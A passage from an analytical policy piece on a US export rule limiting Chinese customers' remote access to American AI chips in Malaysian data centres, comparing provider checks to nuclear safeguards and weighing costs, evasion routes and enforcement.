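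The rule is not the only reason for the caution. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) noted that the Malaysian industry was already facing questions about financing and returns. But the sums at risk are large. Malaysia attracted RM123.5 billion of data centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mustaffa's *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026), and projects that count on demand from Chinese AI companies are the most exposed.

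Providers also face legal uncertainty. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. An operator that relied on the 2009 advice could have to defend contracts it signed years ago.

The licence requirement for remote access does not apply to Chinese customers' commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users. The exemption lets providers keep some business but makes their checks harder. Ownership and chip-hours are on record, but a provider relying on the exemption also has to know what the customer's software does.

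### Who pays in the end

Each party will try to pass the cost on. The provider can easily pass on the cost of the checks themselves. Spreading the $500,000 over 10,000 chips adds $50 a chip, or 0.3% of a year's rent. All customers would pay slightly more, and few would notice.

The cost of lost Chinese business depends on how quickly the provider can find another customer. If a new customer rents the 10,000 chips at a 20% lower price, the provider loses about $35 million a year. If nobody does, it may be unable to repay its loans, and its lenders share the loss. Garcia Herrero expects the main losers to be financiers and Chinese AI companies, which dominate the market for rented computing power in Southeast Asia. Those companies will have to pay more, wait for licences or use less computing power.

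Chipmakers probably lose least for now. While demand exceeds supply, Nvidia can find another buyer for a chip that a Malaysian data centre no longer wants, but it would start to lose sales if supply caught up. The US government, which wanted the rule for national security, pays only to process licences and enforce the rule. The split incentive is wider here than at a reactor. A reactor operator at least benefits from inspections that keep the nuclear trade open, but a Malaysian provider gets little from the rule beyond continued access to American chips.

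### Nuclear operators and cloud providers

A cloud provider is more like a nuclear operator than a reactor vendor. Both run facilities whose main equipment others designed, keep the records an inspector would need, and would have to let the inspector in. The provider's metering logs serve much the same purpose as the operator's accounts of nuclear material, and the threshold of 12 million units is a little like the IAEA's 8 kilograms of plutonium.

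Computing leaves much less evidence behind than a reactor, where an inspector who arrives a year late can still count the spent fuel in the pond. A year after a training run, the chips are running other jobs and the main evidence is the provider's own logs. The inspector therefore needs those logs to be tamper-proof from the start, just as the IAEA needs authentication when it shares an operator's instruments.

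A cloud provider also has a stronger motive than a reactor operator to overlook a breach. The operator earns nothing from the diversion of its fuel unless its government is behind it. The provider is paid by the customer it is supposed to check, and in the example above it received $175 million a year. Nuclear inspectors allow for the possibility that an operator is helping the State cheat, and data centre inspectors would have to make a similar assumption about providers.

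Confidential data is also a harder problem for cloud providers. A nuclear operator mostly protects its own secrets and its vendor's, while a cloud provider holds those of thousands of customers, who have not agreed to an inspection. Checking who a customer is and how much computing it used reveals little, since this requires only the customer's owners and its chip-hours. Checking what the computing was for could mean looking at the customer's code or models. Safeguards agreements require the IAEA to keep States' information confidential. US law keeps export licence applications out of the public record, but a Chinese customer is more likely to worry about what the US government itself will learn.

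### Customers who can move

A cloud customer can copy its data to another provider within days, whereas a utility cannot move its reactor to a country with fewer inspectors. This mobility exposed a serious weakness in the 2024 proposal, which applied to American providers and their resellers. A customer that disliked the checks could have switched to a foreign competitor, leaving the American provider with the cost of the checks and the government with less information than before.

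The November rule closes much of this gap because its limits on remote access depend on the chip, not the provider's nationality. They apply to a European or Malaysian provider that uses covered American chips as well as to an American one operating abroad. According to Morrison Foerster, building the chips into foreign-made servers does not avoid the limits either. Since nearly everyone wants American chips, the rule gives the US government leverage over providers that rules on American cloud companies alone would not.

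Customers can still get around the checks by renting Chinese chips, hiding who owns them behind a chain of companies, or splitting the work among providers. A Chinese company that rented 700 H200s from each of five unconnected providers would have 3,500 chips while staying below the threshold at each one. Training a single large model this way would be slow and awkward because the chips have to exchange results constantly, but running many copies of a finished model would be easy. Each provider would see only its own share, so detecting the split would require comparing records from all five.

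### No international inspectorate

The IAEA could do that kind of comparison for nuclear material because States have agreed to report to it. No organisation has this role for computing. BIS is an agency of one government, and its officials need cooperation from the owner and the host country to look inside a data centre in Malaysia. The rule is meant to secure that cooperation by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system.

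Malaysia has complied so far. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported that the government told data centres to follow the US rules. Malaysia also advised operators not to host or serve seven companies on a US blacklist, including Singapore-based Megaspeed, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026).

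In this arrangement the host government does part of the job that a State authority does in the nuclear system, but it is enforcing another country's export law and has no treaty of its own to justify doing so. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has good reason to keep the supplier of the chips happy. A country with less to lose might not enforce the checks. Chinese companies are also unlikely to accept checks whose only purpose is to restrict them, whereas members of the non-proliferation treaty get assurance about their neighbours in return for accepting inspectors.

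### Checks before the rule

Cloud providers adopted identity checks for billing, fraud and sanctions long before anyone asked for them as a form of AI governance, because the checks protect providers' money or keep them within the law. There is much less evidence of providers volunteering checks that would drive customers away. Microsoft publicly supported know-your-customer rules for powerful AI in 2023, but a large company that already runs such checks gives up little by supporting them, and a rule would impose the same cost on its smaller rivals. Some data centre operators signed up for Nvidia's location tool while it was optional, but the tool does not check customers.

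The loans delayed in November are better evidence of how operators behave when they are not compelled to act. Operators had reason to expect a restriction on remote access, since the House had passed its bill in January and Wiley calls the rule "long-awaited". Yet they were still seeking billions of dollars for data centres that would serve ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. This was rational for each of them, because an operator that turned away a Chinese customer early would have given up rent it could have collected until the law changed.

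Operators could have recorded each customer's ultimate owner, kept groups of machines separable, and added a contract clause allowing suspension if export rules changed, all without turning anyone away. According to Faisal, banks now want export-control clauses before they will finance new projects. A bank can insist on those terms before the operator has bought its chips or signed its customers, when they cost least to meet.
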